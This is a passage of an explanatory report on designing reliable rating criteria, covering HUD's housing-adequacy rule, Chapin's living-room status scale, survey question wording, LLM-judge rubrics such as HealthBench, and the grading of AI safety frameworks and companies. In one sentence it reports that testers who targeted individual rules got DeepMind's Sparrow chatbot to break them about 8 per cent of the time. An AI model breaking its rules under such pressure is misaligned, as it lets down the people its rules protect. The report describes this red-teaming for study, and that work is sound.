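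Two interviewers who get the same answers from Maria must reach the same verdict, whatever their own ideas of adequacy. The verdict depends on the choices HUD made when it wrote the rule and on how accurately Maria answers.

### Which defects decide the result

In practice, a single question accounts for most severely inadequate homes. Eggers and Moumen averaged the results for 2005, 2007 and 2009, when about 1.7 per cent of occupied homes were in this category:

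| Reason | Share of severely inadequate homes |
|---|---|
| Shared bathroom | 55.0% |
| Heating failures | 29.0% |
| No hot and cold running water | 8.9% |
| No bathtub or shower | 8.0% |
| No flush toilet | 6.6% |
| Five or six signs of disrepair | 3.6% |
| No electricity | 2.9% |
| Inadequate wiring | 0.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some homes had several problems, but more than 90 per cent of homes had only one. The leaks, holes and cracks that most people probably picture in a bad home hardly affect the severe category.

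The question about sharing is also odd. The interviewer first explains that some people live in areas where houses lack complete plumbing and so have to use other people's bathrooms. The interviewer then asks whether anyone who lives elsewhere, apart from guests and workers, regularly uses the respondent's bathroom. A home with a good bathroom can therefore be classed as severely inadequate because the household lets a neighbour without one use it.

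Of the homes reported as sharing a bathroom in 2005, only 1.7 per cent were reported as sharing one in 2007, and the figure for 2007 to 2009 was 5.9 per cent. Eggers and Moumen find this puzzling, because two flats in a building that share a bathroom should go on sharing it for years. A home might lend its bathroom to a neighbour temporarily, but only if the neighbour lacks some plumbing, and too few homes did. They calculate that in 2011 borrowing neighbours could account for at most 47 per cent of the homes that only shared a bathroom. The remaining homes, at least 53 per cent, should have been sharing within a building and still been doing so at the next survey. The most likely explanation is that many people who answer yes do not share a bathroom in the sense HUD intended.

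### How stable the classification is

Severely inadequate homes rarely stay in that category. Of the homes that were severely inadequate in 2005 and still occupied in 2007, 81 per cent had become adequate, 7 per cent were moderately inadequate and 12 per cent were still severely inadequate. The results for 2007 to 2009 were almost identical. Moderately inadequate homes changed category less often, with about a third still moderately inadequate two years later.

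Some of this change is real, since landlords repair heating. Homes that lacked a basic fixture changed less. Between 52 and 88 per cent of homes without a bath or shower, or without a flush toilet, lacked the same fixture at the next survey. Each percentage is rough because it is based on only 26 to 37 homes.

Repeat interviews give a better idea of how much of the change is error, because they leave less time for repairs. From 1973 to 1981 the Census Bureau reinterviewed roughly 20,000 households about four weeks after the first interview. Newman and Garboden reproduce the results for most of the items in the rule. In 1976 only 2 per cent of all answers about holes in the floor changed, but 58 per cent of the people who had reported holes the first time now reported none. Half of the reports of open cracks or holes inside the home also disappeared, as did three quarters of the reports of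 exposed wiring.

When a defect is rare, many reports of it can be wrong even if nearly everyone answers correctly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 homes have a hole in the floor, and 1 per cent of the other residents mistakenly say that theirs does too, perhaps because they misheard the question. That gives about 10 true reports and 10 false ones, so about half of the reports are wrong. If the mistakes are random, most of the residents who made them will not repeat them at the next interview.

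Newman and Garboden conclude that a quarter or more of the homes classified as inadequate may be adequate. They point out that the second interview was sometimes with a different household member, and that four weeks is long enough for some repairs. Even so, the results are a good reason to ask again, or send someone to look, before acting on a report of a rare defect.

### Does the rule measure housing quality?

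Many researchers use the three categories as a measure of housing quality. Newman and Garboden tested whether that is justified, starting with how far the 15 items in the rule go together. They used Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha and concerns agreement between items, not raters. For k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ² / s_T²),

where sᵢ² is the variance of item i across homes and s_T² is the variance of the total score. If homes with one defect tend to have others, the totals vary widely and alpha is high. If defects occur independently of each other, alpha is close to zero.

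Alpha was 0.37 for all homes, well below the usual standard of 0.70. It was only 0.58 even for a group of very similar homes (two-bedroom terraced houses that lower-income tenants rented in central cities). Newman and Garboden take this to mean that the items do not measure a single underlying quality.

How much a low alpha matters depends on how the list of defects is used. A home without a toilet is unfit to live in whether or not its paint is peeling, so a list of disqualifying defects can be sound even if the defects are only weakly related. A low alpha is a more serious problem for a researcher who treats the three categories as points on a scale from good to bad housing.

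A second analysis estimated how well each item distinguishes homes in worse general repair from homes in better repair. Holes in the floor, peeling paint and cracks were the best indicators. Incomplete plumbing was a poor one, yet one plumbing defect is usually enough for a home to be rated severely inadequate, while it takes five signs of disrepair to get the same rating. No item helped to distinguish among the 95 per cent of homes that count as adequate.

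If the categories reflected quality, homes in worse categories should also have lower values and rents. Newman and Garboden found that owners of moderately inadequate homes reported values 20 to 22 per cent lower than owners of otherwise similar adequate homes, but severe inadequacy made no detectable difference to values or rents. Emrath and Taylor, using data from 2009, found no significant effect of either category. Residents' satisfaction matched the categories better. People in moderately inadequate homes were 19 percentage points less likely than those in adequate homes to rate their home 9 or 10 out of 10, and the difference was similar for people in severely inadequate homes.

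The bathroom question may explain the lack of an effect on prices. Eggers and Moumen suggest that if the survey measures sharing incorrectly, more than half of the severe category could be ordinary homes, which would sell or rent at ordinary prices.

Emrath and Taylor, who work for the National Association of Home Builders, proposed a different list. A single-family house would be inadequate if it had missing siding, broken windows, a damaged foundation, a sagging roof or holes in the floor. Their list classified 8.5 per cent of occupied single-family homes as inadequate, compared with 3.5 per cent under HUD's rule. Houses with these defects were worth about 11 per cent less than similar ones without them. But Emrath and Taylor picked the defects because they lowered prices, so this is weak evidence that their list is a better measure of adequacy.

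### Why adequacy is narrower than quality

HUD's rule sets a minimum. A home with a sagging roof, broken windows and two leaks can still be adequate, because the roof and windows are not on the list and two leaks are not enough to make it inadequate. Eggers and Moumen (2013), in *A Measure of (Poor) Housing Quality*, wanted to track how rented homes decline, and found that the adequacy categories captured little of that decline.

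They therefore built a Poor Quality Index, which adds up points for a much longer list of defects. They set the points so that each way of being severely inadequate scores at least 10. Having no electricity scores 10, exposed wiring scores 4, and each blown fuse scores 1. Maria's home scores 7 for its wiring and fuses, 8 for the cold spell and the two heating failures, and 8 for the two leaks, the crack and the mice, for a total of 23. A home whose only defect is having no electricity scores 10, yet HUD's rule puts it in a worse category than Maria's.

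The index uses more of what residents report, but its weights are based largely on the judgement of two researchers, who considered exposed wiring slightly more serious than a room without a socket. They also warn that a home scoring 20 is not necessarily twice as bad as one scoring 10.

### Changes to the questions

Comparisons over time are reliable only if the questions stay the same, and several have changed. Before 1997, peeling paint counted as a defect if it covered more than one square foot (144 square inches). Since then the limit has been 8 by 11 inches (88 square inches), so a patch of 100 square inches now counts when it previously did not. In the same year, the rodent item changed from signs of rats or mice in the building to rats seen in the home. In 2007 HUD removed the criteria on hallway lights, stairs and railings in shared buildings because the survey had stopped asking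 some of those questions.

Trends in the plumbing figures can be misleading. Eggers and Moumen list 574,000 homes with severe plumbing problems in 1987, 2.5 million in 1989 and 1.4 million in 1993. The real number of such homes does not change that quickly. HUD and the Census Bureau were dissatisfied with the 1987 plumbing data, and Eggers and Moumen suspect that the later jumps also reflect changes in measurement. The fall in severely inadequate homes, from roughly 5 per cent in 1975 to around 2 per cent in 1997, is probably largely real, but its exact size is uncertain.

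### Do residents' ratings reflect their homes or their attitudes?

The survey also asks residents for an overall opinion of their home. In 1976 they could answer excellent, good, fair or poor, which Casey scored from 1 for excellent to 4 for poor. Black residents rated their homes lower on average than White residents did. Black owners averaged 2.00 and White owners 1.65, while Black renters averaged 2.53 and White renters 2.13. Either the two groups lived in different homes, or they judged similar homes differently, in which case the ratings would contain observer bias.

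Casey used the survey's more concrete questions to separate these explanations. He calculated how white owners' ratings depended on twelve features, including the value and age of the house, whether it had holes, leaks or rats, and the owner's age and education. He then put Black owners' details into the same equation to predict how white owners in similar circumstances would have rated such homes. The predicted rating was 1.92, which left only 0.08 of the original 0.35 gap unexplained. For renters, 0.16 of a 0.40 gap remained unexplained.

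Casey's conclusion that there is no significant difference due to race alone is somewhat stronger than the evidence allows. The remaining gaps were small but too large to be chance, and the features in his equations explained less than a fifth of the variation in owners' ratings of their homes. The remainder could reflect attitudes, or defects the survey did not cover. Casey also reports that most of it vanished once he accounted for region and residents' opinions of their neighbourhood. But a generally harsh person will rate both home and neighbourhood low, so using one opinion to explain the other could hide the bias he was looking for.

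A more direct test is to have both groups rate the same homes. Casey describes a study that did this by showing college students in Pittsburgh pictures of different types of housing. It found that the rater's race had a negligible effect. However, two national satisfaction surveys found that Black residents rated their housing lower, even after allowing for differences in social and economic status. Those surveys compared people in different homes, so unmeasured differences in the housing could explain the result.

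## Choosing the parts

HUD's rule for inadequate homes counts rats but not mice, and cracks in walls but not sagging roofs. Choices like these determine which homes are rated inadequate. A designer replacing a vague question can find sub-questions in a definition of the quality being judged, the purpose of the rating, the reasons experts give for their judgements, and the cases on which raters disagree.

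### Where sub-questions come from

The obvious place to start looking for parts is a definition of what is being judged. In 1928 the American sociologist F. Stuart Chapin defined a family's socio-economic status as its position relative to prevailing average standards in four things: cultural possessions, effective income, material possessions and participation in the group activities of the community. Sewell (1940), in *The Construction and Standardization of a Scale*, calls this the first comprehensive definition. Chapin's definition gives four narrower questions, and anyone who objects can say which part they would add or remove. But someone still has to choose what a definition includes, and Chapin's leaves out occupation, which according to Sewell was the single measure of status that researchers in cities used most.

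The purpose of the rating can help settle which definition to use. A school that wants to help families pay for a trip and a historian who wants to know who ran a town might both ask whether a family had high status. The school needs sub-questions about income, while the historian needs ones about offices and memberships. A list that suits one purpose can mislead people who use it for another, as happened when researchers treated HUD's minimum standard as a measure of housing quality.

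Experts can supply parts that no definition mentions. The designer asks experienced people to judge real cases and explain each verdict, then turns their reasons into questions. Sewell describes how E. L. Kirkpatrick built a scale for rating the living standards of farm families, using suggestions from 100 people in farming, home economics and related fields. Sewell approved of consulting them, but complained that Kirkpatrick did not show how their opinions had led to the items and scores. If nobody records that step, readers can mistake the designer's own preferences for the experts' opinions. Experts may also leave out whatever they take for granted, so it helps to show them some very bad cases as well as good ones.

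Disagreements show where the existing wording causes trouble. Anna and Ben disagreed mostly about families whose income and education pointed in different directions, and the designer learned from those families what to ask about. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) turned this idea into a procedure for a panel of five LLM judges. They split each rubric into sub-criteria and calculated how often the ten pairs of judges gave different verdicts on each one. A model then rewrote the most disputed sub-criteria, up to five at a time and never more than half the list. The procedure is easy to apply because it needs no correct answers, but it cannot find a part that every rater overlooks. In their test on news summaries, the judges came to agree more with each other but no more with human experts.

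Designers of AI evaluations can also draw criteria from other sources. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes criteria based on the task's instructions, on model outputs, and on established sources such as statutes or financial guidelines. Past model outputs are useful because they contain failures that nobody would have thought to put in a definition.

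### Two checks on the list

After drafting a list of parts, the designer can look for things that pass every part but lack the property, and for things that fail a part but still have it.

The two sub-questions about professions at the beginning of this report ask about income and about working thirty hours a week. A full-time pickpocket passes both, but few people would call picking pockets a profession, so the list lacks a question, perhaps about training or a recognised body of knowledge. A judge who sits two days a week fails the question about hours but plainly has a profession, so the designer should drop that question, lower the cut-off or let other answers outweigh it. HUD's rule fails the first check because it ignores sagging roofs and the second because it asks about shared bathrooms.

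Sometimes people disagree about the counterexample. If only half of the designer's colleagues think homemaking is a profession, the example can't show whether the income question is a mistake. The disagreement means that "profession" is ambiguous, and the designer has to decide whether it includes homemaking by going back to the purpose of the rating.

One way to find test cases is to take a clear example of the property and spoil one part at a time. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *From Structure to Validity* to test whether LLM judges would notice flaws in AI answers. They started with an answer that met every criterion experts had written for it, then edited it as little as possible to break one or more of them. A designer can show spoiled cases to a colleague who has not seen the list of parts and ask for an overall verdict. If the colleague never objects when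 a particular part is missing, that part may not belong on the list.

### Parts and proxies: Chapin's living room

A part helps make up the property, so changing the part can change the property, whereas a proxy only tends to accompany it. Under Chapin's definition, income is part of a family's status, while a fireplace is mostly a sign that the family has money.

Chapin began by measuring each part of his definition of status, but ended up using proxies. He built one scale for each of the four parts and found that the score for living-room equipment correlated highly with the combined score of all four. He concluded that the living room alone was a fair index of status and drew up a list of 53 items to look for there. By 1933 he had cut this to the 17 objects and features that best separated widely different social classes, plus four ratings of the condition of the room and its contents.

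An interviewer looked around the room and added up points. These are some of the items that Habicurious' *We Are What We Sit On*, a blog post about the scale, lists:

| Item in the living room | Points |
|---|---|
| Hardwood floor | +10 |
| Softwood floor | +6 |
| Large rug | +8 |
| Armchair | +8 each |
| Bookcase with books | +8 each |
| Radio | +8 |
| Window with drapes | +2 each |
| Alarm clock | −2 |
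| Sewing machine | −2 |
| Kerosene lamp | −2 |

Suppose a family's living room has a hardwood floor, a large rug, two armchairs, a radio, three windows with drapes, an alarm clock and a sewing machine. Before anyone rates the room's condition, the family scores 10 + 8 + 16 + 8 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 44. If they move the alarm clock and the sewing machine to the bedroom, their score rises to 48, although their income and place in the community haven't changed.

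The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Chapin's definition of status includes material possessions, so an armchair is a very small part of it. But the living-room scale also used the armchair to stand in for income and community life, and it is weak evidence of either.

The scale was very consistent. Sewell reports a reliability of 0.96 when interviewers scored the homes of 50 professional men twice. It was less closely related to other measures of status, with correlation ratios of 0.57 for occupation and 0.44 for income across 442 homes. Squaring these ratios shows that the scale shared roughly a third of its variation with occupation and a fifth with income. That may be enough to compare the averages of two neighbourhoods, but it is a poor basis for a decision about the Millers. Sewell also warned that with so few items, an unusual object could distort one family's score.

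There was still a case for using proxies. Sewell points out that few farmers kept accounts, that their answers about income in interviews tended to be unreliable, and that their income rose and fell with the weather and prices. An interviewer can count armchairs in a few seconds, and two interviewers will usually get the same number.

Lists of objects go out of date, however. A kerosene lamp can separate richer homes from poorer ones only while some homes have electric light and others don't. A radio worth 8 points helps separate families while radios are expensive, but once everyone owns one, it just adds 8 points to every score. What an object indicates can also change. Washington Monthly's *What's Your Social Class* (2012) reproduces a living-room scale that the literary scholar Paul Fussell published in 1983, in which a hardwood floor adds 4 points and each new oriental rug subtracts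 2. Fussell meant it as a game, so it isn't evidence about how well such scales work, but it suggests that a rug no longer simply meant money. People can also buy the listed objects to raise their scores if anything important depends on them. The parts of status, such as income, change more slowly, although the amount that counts as a high income has to be updated.

### Choosing parts by correlation

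Designers often end up with proxies because they choose items by correlation. In 1930 M. J. McCormick published a scale of "social adequacy", which Sewell describes. It started from 249 families in 14 groups, with 114 families counted as adequate and 135 as "sub-adequate". Twenty-five judges ranked the groups. McCormick tested 100 possible items against the ranking and kept those that correlated with it above 0.30 or below −0.30.

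Scores on the finished scale correlated 0.93 with the ranking. A high correlation was expected, because McCormick had chosen the items for their correlation with that ranking. Sewell's objection was more basic. The families had originally counted as adequate if they were economically independent, which nobody needs 69 items to establish. If adequacy means something more, the scale may have measured socio-economic status instead.

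Qian and colleagues had a similar problem with criteria for judging AI answers. They had models propose revised criteria, tested these on six sample answers, and favoured those that distinguished between answers and on which judges agreed. The selected criteria did better on both measures with other answers, but about 18 per cent were invalid because they did not fit what the task required. When Qian and colleagues discarded the invalid criteria before selecting by test results, they kept about half of the improvement over criteria that a model had simply written from the task. A designer can likewise first find candidates that make sense as parts, then use correlations to choose among them.

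### One fixed list, or criteria for each case

A designer can use the same list of criteria for every case or write new criteria for each. DeepMind used a fixed list in an early AI example, Sparrow, a research chatbot it described in 2022. It replaced the general question of whether Sparrow's replies were harmful with questions about 23 specific rules, including rules against making threats and pretending to have a human identity. DeepMind wrote the rules after studying earlier research on harmful language and consulting experts. Specific rules also let testers target one at a time, and when people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so about 8 per cent of the time.

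A fixed list of questions makes cases comparable, and raters become familiar with it. It works less well when different things matter in each case. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a baby's fever. A fixed list might include "Is the answer complete?", which is another vague judgement question. A doctor who reads the conversation can instead ask whether the answer checks the baby's age, names the signs that call for urgent care, and avoids recommending aspirin.

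HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, works in this second way. For each of 5,000 conversations, physicians from a group of 262 wrote criteria for what a good answer should do and what it should avoid. A language model then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points for those criteria add up to a score. HealthBench also has 34 categories of criteria that recur in many conversations, so it keeps some of the comparability of a fixed list.

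OpenAI checked the grading against physicians' yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians often disagreed, so even the majority verdict is an imperfect standard. The check also covers only how graders apply existing criteria, not whether the physician who wrote the criteria for a conversation left something out.

Writing criteria for each case moves some of the observer's influence from the rating to the choice of criteria. Two physicians might write different criteria for the same conversation, and an answer could score well on one set and badly on the other even if every rater applied both perfectly. A designer can measure this effect by having two experts independently write criteria for a sample of cases and comparing the scores that the same answers get under each set.

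The other drawback is cost, which is a reason to have a language model write the criteria. Qian and colleagues tested this on 1,500 tasks from HealthBench and another benchmark, using a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash. When it wrote a plain list, it recovered 52 per cent of the experts' criteria according to one judge model and 42 per cent according to another. When it first named broad topics and then divided them up, it recovered 57 and 44 per cent. A plain list did nearly as well by the first judge's count (also about 57 per cent) when the model had as many attempts. Stronger models may recover more. The ten-point gap between the judges on the first plain list is a reason for caution about all these figures, because whether two criteria mean the same thing is also a vague question.

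### Is this company's safety plan adequate?

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for keeping the risks of their most capable systems at an acceptable level. These frameworks mainly concern catastrophes such as biological attacks or loss of control over an AI system. Asking whether a framework is adequate is as vague as asking whether a home is adequate, and the answer is harder to check by looking.

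In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) start from the purpose of a plan. They ask whether the plan would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can verify both. These questions roughly match three outcomes in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The rubric divides the questions into seven criteria and 21 indicators. The right-hand column below shows some of what a grader still has to decide.

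| Criterion | Indicators | Left to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Credibility** | Clear causal pathways from the plan to lower risk; empirical evidence for them; expert agreement | What level of risk is acceptable |
| **Robustness** | Safety margins; overlapping methods; stress tests; revisions | When a margin is adequate |
| **Feasibility** | Difficulty of the commitments; staff competence; resources | How much time, money and talent is enough |
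| **Compliance** | Clear responsibility; incentives; monitoring; oversight | How strong the incentives must be |
| **Empowerment** | Staff access to resources; autonomy | How much autonomy is sufficient |
| **Transparency** | Clarity; comprehensiveness; stated reasons | Which omissions matter |
| **External scrutiny** | Independent expert review; audits of how the company carries out the plan | Who counts as independent |

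Some of these indicators are close to factual. For example, a grader with the right documents can establish whether a third party audits the company. Others are still vague, such as "Does the framework contain adequate safety margins?", which leaves the grader to decide what "adequate" means. Alaga and colleagues note that there is no universal standard for acceptable risk and that each developer sets its own. If one grader accepts the company's threshold and another applies a personal one, they could give the same plan very different grades for credibility.

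Graders give a plan a letter from A to F on each criterion. A plan gets a C if it satisfies the core aspects of the criterion, has "notable" areas for improvement and shows slightly less effort than the stakes call for. It gets a D if it partially satisfies the criterion, has "major" areas for improvement and shows too little effort for the stakes. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders may find the six levels hard to tell apart and may score inconsistently. They illustrate the rubric with grades for five hypothetical plans, but report no trial in which people graded real ones.

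They also advise against a single overall grade because it would hide important differences. That is reasonable for a company that wants to know what to improve. But a regulator who has to accept or reject a plan still needs to decide whether, say, a B for transparency makes up for a D for credibility.

Counterexamples show where the rubric needs care. A company can make its plan more feasible by promising less, so a high feasibility grade is reassuring only if the credibility grade is also high. Revisions count in a plan's favour if they are "appropriate", but a company can also revise a plan to weaken it. Conversely, a company that refused to train any dangerous system might be safe without stress tests or an incentive scheme.

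### How the AI Safety Index reaches its grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than plans. The Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it published this fourth edition in July 2026. The index covers nine AI companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The grades come about as follows:

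1. Staff collect evidence for each indicator from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered.
2. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade for each domain. Not every expert grades every domain.
3. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades in each domain.
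4. The average of the six domain scores is the company's overall score.

Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral lowest with 0.33, an F. Judging by the published scores, the Institute rounds letter grades down. OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C in the results table, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+ (although a sentence elsewhere in the report gives it a C+). If all seven experts had graded every domain, one expert raising one grade by 0.3 would have added 0.3 / 7 / 6, or about 0.007, to the overall score. Three such changes would have given OpenAI a C+, so the difference between those two letters means very little.

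A fixed rule combines the domain grades, but within a domain, reviewers have grading scales and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. In the safety frameworks domain, they weigh how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. One reviewer may care most about numerical thresholds and another about who can stop a release. Because individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell which view produced the average. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent.

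This discretion also lets people change their criteria from case to case, as they may have done in the hiring experiments. This edition of the index added military use of AI as an indicator. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use, and that xAI and Mistral also seek defence work, yet reviewers explicitly weighed the subject only for Anthropic. They may have had a good reason, since they were partly responding to a reported link between Anthropic and a strike on a school. But readers can't tell from the published grades whether the other companies would have scored lower if reviewers had treated the indicator the same way for them.

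Several indicators are also closer to proxies than to parts. One records whether a company completed the Institute's own survey. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, but each got a D− for safety frameworks rather than an F, partly for signing voluntary commitments and partly for having safety teams. The index relies mainly on what companies disclose. The Institute says this makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little about them, and that it cannot independently verify what companies claim.

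The reviewers' comments raise more specific questions than the indicators do. The reviewers criticise OpenAI's framework for letting leadership override its safety advisers, several companies for setting thresholds without numbers, and the leading developers for making commitments that weaken if competitors do not take similar precautions. A designer could turn these complaints into sub-questions. Can anyone other than the chief executive stop a release? Does the plan state a measurable result that triggers stronger safeguards? Does the commitment still hold if a competitor ignores the same risk? A grader could answer each question by pointing to a passage in the plan or noting that there is none.

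## Writing sub-questions that different raters answer alike

"Can anyone other than the chief executive stop a release?" is much narrower than "Is the company well governed?", but two graders could still answer it differently. If the board can dismiss the chief executive but has no direct say over releases, one grader might say yes and the other no. Better wording prevents many such disagreements, and definitions and examples can prevent more.

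### Rules of wording

| Rule | Bad version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask one thing** | Does the home have working heating and hot water? | Did the heating come on during the visit? Did hot water run from the kitchen tap? |
| **Name what to look at** | Has the applicant led a team? | Does the CV list a job in which the applicant supervised other staff? |
| **Fix the comparison** | Is the family's income high? | Is the family's income above the national median for a household of its size? |
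| **Fix the time span** | Does the lift break down? | Has the lift been out of service at any time since 1 March? |
| **Replace words of degree with thresholds** | Does the essay contain many spelling mistakes? | Does the first page contain more than five misspelt words? |
| **Allow "does not apply" and "cannot tell"** | Did the landlord fix the last reported fault within 14 days? Yes / No | The same question, with the answers Yes / No / Tenant reported no fault / Cannot tell from the file |

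Raters may answer a double question differently when one half is true and the other false. If the heating works but there is no hot water, one rater may say no because something is missing, while another says yes because they think heating matters more.

Raters who don't know where to look will look in different places. One might judge the applicant's leadership from the CV and another from a reference letter. With the repaired question, both use the CV, but they will miss someone who ran a lifeboat crew as a volunteer and didn't list it as a job.

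Even a familiar phrase like "the past year" can mean the last twelve months or the last calendar year. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, avoided this ambiguity by asking about furniture bought "during the past year, that is since July of 1995".

Thresholds can replace a judgement altogether. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) rated language models' explanations of software failures. They counted an explanation as readable if a formula that estimates the school grade a reader needs put it at grade 12 or below, and as drawing on the actual code if it referred to at least two specific lines or functions. Anyone who applies these rules will get the same result, but an explanation that cites two irrelevant lines also passes the second one. The more exact a threshold is, the more its designer needs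 to check that it still measures the intended quality.

The last rule is to offer "cannot tell" as an answer alongside yes and no. Without it, a rater whose file contains no repair records has to guess. If the tenant never reported a fault, one rater will count that in the landlord's favour and another will count it against the landlord. When a question often gets the answer "cannot tell", the designer knows it needs fuller files or a different source. Some raters will choose this answer to save effort, so it helps to make them note what was missing.

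### When the parts are vague too

Sub-questions such as "Is the report clear?" and "Is it relevant?" are still vague. One rater might call a report clear because its sentences are short, and another because its argument is easy to follow. The survey researcher Tom W. Smith found that people understood "confidence" in four ways: as trust, as capability, as attention to the common good, and as serving their own interests. Replacing "Is this a good hospital?" with "Do you have confidence in its doctors?" would therefore only replace one ambiguous word with another.

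Offering only two answers doesn't solve this problem. Porbeck and colleagues asked 12 people with a software engineering background to pass or fail 24 explanations on four criteria, and to rate how hard each criterion was to apply.

| Criterion | "Pass" verdicts | Explanations on which all 12 agreed | Difficulty (1 = easiest, 5 = hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 10 of 24 | 2.24 |
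| Explains it clearly | 78% | 4 of 24 | 2.49 |
| Helps the developer act | 90% | 9 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Is brief | 58% | 0 of 24 | 2.82 |

Some of the unanimity could be due to chance, since 12 people who each passed 91 per cent of the explanations at random would all agree on about a third of them. The verdicts on brevity look close to guesswork. On average, 8 of the 12 people sided with the majority, compared with the 7.6 expected if each had passed 58 per cent of the explanations at random.

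A designer can find the vague words in a draft by asking what a rater would point to to justify a yes. For "Is it clear?", colleagues will probably point to different things. These can become questions that a rater can answer by checking the text, such as "Does the first paragraph state the recommendation?" and "Does the report explain each abbreviation where it first appears?"

### Ordinary words also need definitions

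People can interpret even concrete-seeming words differently. In *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, Conrad and Schober describe an experiment, also published as a journal article in 1997, that used 12 questions about jobs, housing and purchases from large US government surveys. The agencies had tested all 12 questions in advance and had official definitions for the key terms.

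In 43 telephone interviews, respondents answered these questions about invented floor plans, receipts and life stories, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Half of the cases were easy. For a question about how many half bathrooms a house had, the easy floor plan might show a room with a toilet and a sink, which plainly counts. The hard version showed a room with only one fixture, and the official definition requires two.

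All 22 interviewers learned the definitions. Half had to read the question aloud as written and could not explain it. The other half read the same question but could then explain its terms in their own words, whether or not the respondent asked.

| | Correct answers, easy cases | Correct answers, hard cases | Median interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanations** | 97% | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| **Explanations allowed** | 98% | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

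Explanations made no difference in the easy cases, so a designer who tests a question only on typical cases will not notice that it needs a definition. The researchers built the hard cases to depend on the definitions, so the 28 per cent figure does not measure how often people misunderstand surveys in real life.

The study from 2000 tested whether such cases occur in real life. Researchers interviewed 227 people across the United States twice, about a week apart, using ten questions about their homes and purchases. Nobody received explanations in the first interview. In the second, 109 people received them and 118 did not. Those who received explanations changed their answers more often, and the reasons they gave fitted the official definitions better. The researchers had no records to check the answers against, but the group without explanations shows how much people change their answers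 anyway.

Conrad and Schober conclude that testing and rewording alone cannot easily remove these misunderstandings. In one of their examples, a babysitter who works for several families is asked whether she has more than one job. The US labour force survey counts her work as one job, which few people would guess, and no short question could cover every such case.

A definition that raters have to ask for won't reach everyone who needs it. In *Conversational Interviewing*, Conrad summarises two further laboratory studies in which people misread terms such as "household furniture" and "living in a house". They understood the terms better when interviewers explained them on request, and best when interviewers also stepped in unasked. People who misunderstand a word often don't realise it, so the definition belongs on the form, next to the question. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) point out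 that under the strictest interviewing rules, interviewers may tell anyone who asks what a question means "whatever it means to you", a reply that invites observer bias.

A question with an exact threshold still needs its terms defined. Schober (2018), in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, reports that people interpreted "Have you smoked more than 100 cigarettes?" very differently, and that discussing the definition did not always clear up the confusion. One person might count a few puffs of a friend's cigarette, while another might count only cigarettes smoked to the end.

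Interviewers who explain questions in their own words could introduce a new bias if each explains them differently. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, tested for this in a national face-to-face survey and found that answers improved and differences between interviewers did not grow substantially. A rating project can reduce the risk further by having one person answer all the raters' questions and send each answer to every rater.

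### Examples as anchors

Examples can show raters where a boundary lies, as photographs seem to have done for housing conditions in Dallas. The best-studied case is the American Society of Anesthesiologists' physical status classification, which anaesthetists use to assess patients before an operation. Class I patients are healthy, class II patients have "mild systemic disease" and class III patients have "severe systemic disease", so the choice between II and III depends on how the rater interprets "mild" and "severe". In *ASA physical status classifications* (1978), 255 anaesthetists classified ten invented patients and on average rated only 5.9 of them consistently. Age, obesity, anaemia and past heart attacks caused the most controversy.

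In 2014 the Society added examples, many with thresholds. A body mass index (BMI) between 30 and 40 is an example of class II, and a BMI of 40 or more is an example of class III. A heart attack more than three months ago belongs in class III, and a more recent one in class IV.

Hurwitz and colleagues tested these examples on ten more invented patients, whose details appear in *Does Adding Examples to the American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* (2015). Clinicians classified the patients in an online questionnaire, first with only the definitions and then with the examples as well. The examples raised the scores of clinicians trained in anaesthesia from 5.8 correct answers out of ten to 7.7, and the scores of those without that training from 5.4 to 8.0, which removed the specialists' small initial advantage.

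Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same patients twice, because no group classified them twice without the examples. The answer key also follows the examples. It puts a man with a BMI of 42 who walks two miles a day in class III because of his BMI alone. A clinician who considered his condition mild would have disagreed with the key, but would not obviously have misapplied the definition. The experiment is good evidence that examples get people to apply the same standard, but it provides little evidence on whether that standard is right.

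Another patient in the set shows why "cannot tell" is useful. She is 81, reports no medical problems and has not seen a doctor for 20 years. The key puts her in class I, although she could have an undiagnosed illness.

Publishing the examples seems to have achieved little by itself in hospitals. In *Impact of the Addition of Examples to the American Society of Anesthesiologists*, Fielding-Singh, Willingham and colleagues (2020) compared records from before and after 2014 for patients with any of four conditions for which the examples set a minimum class. They found no significant change in how often clinicians chose too low a class.

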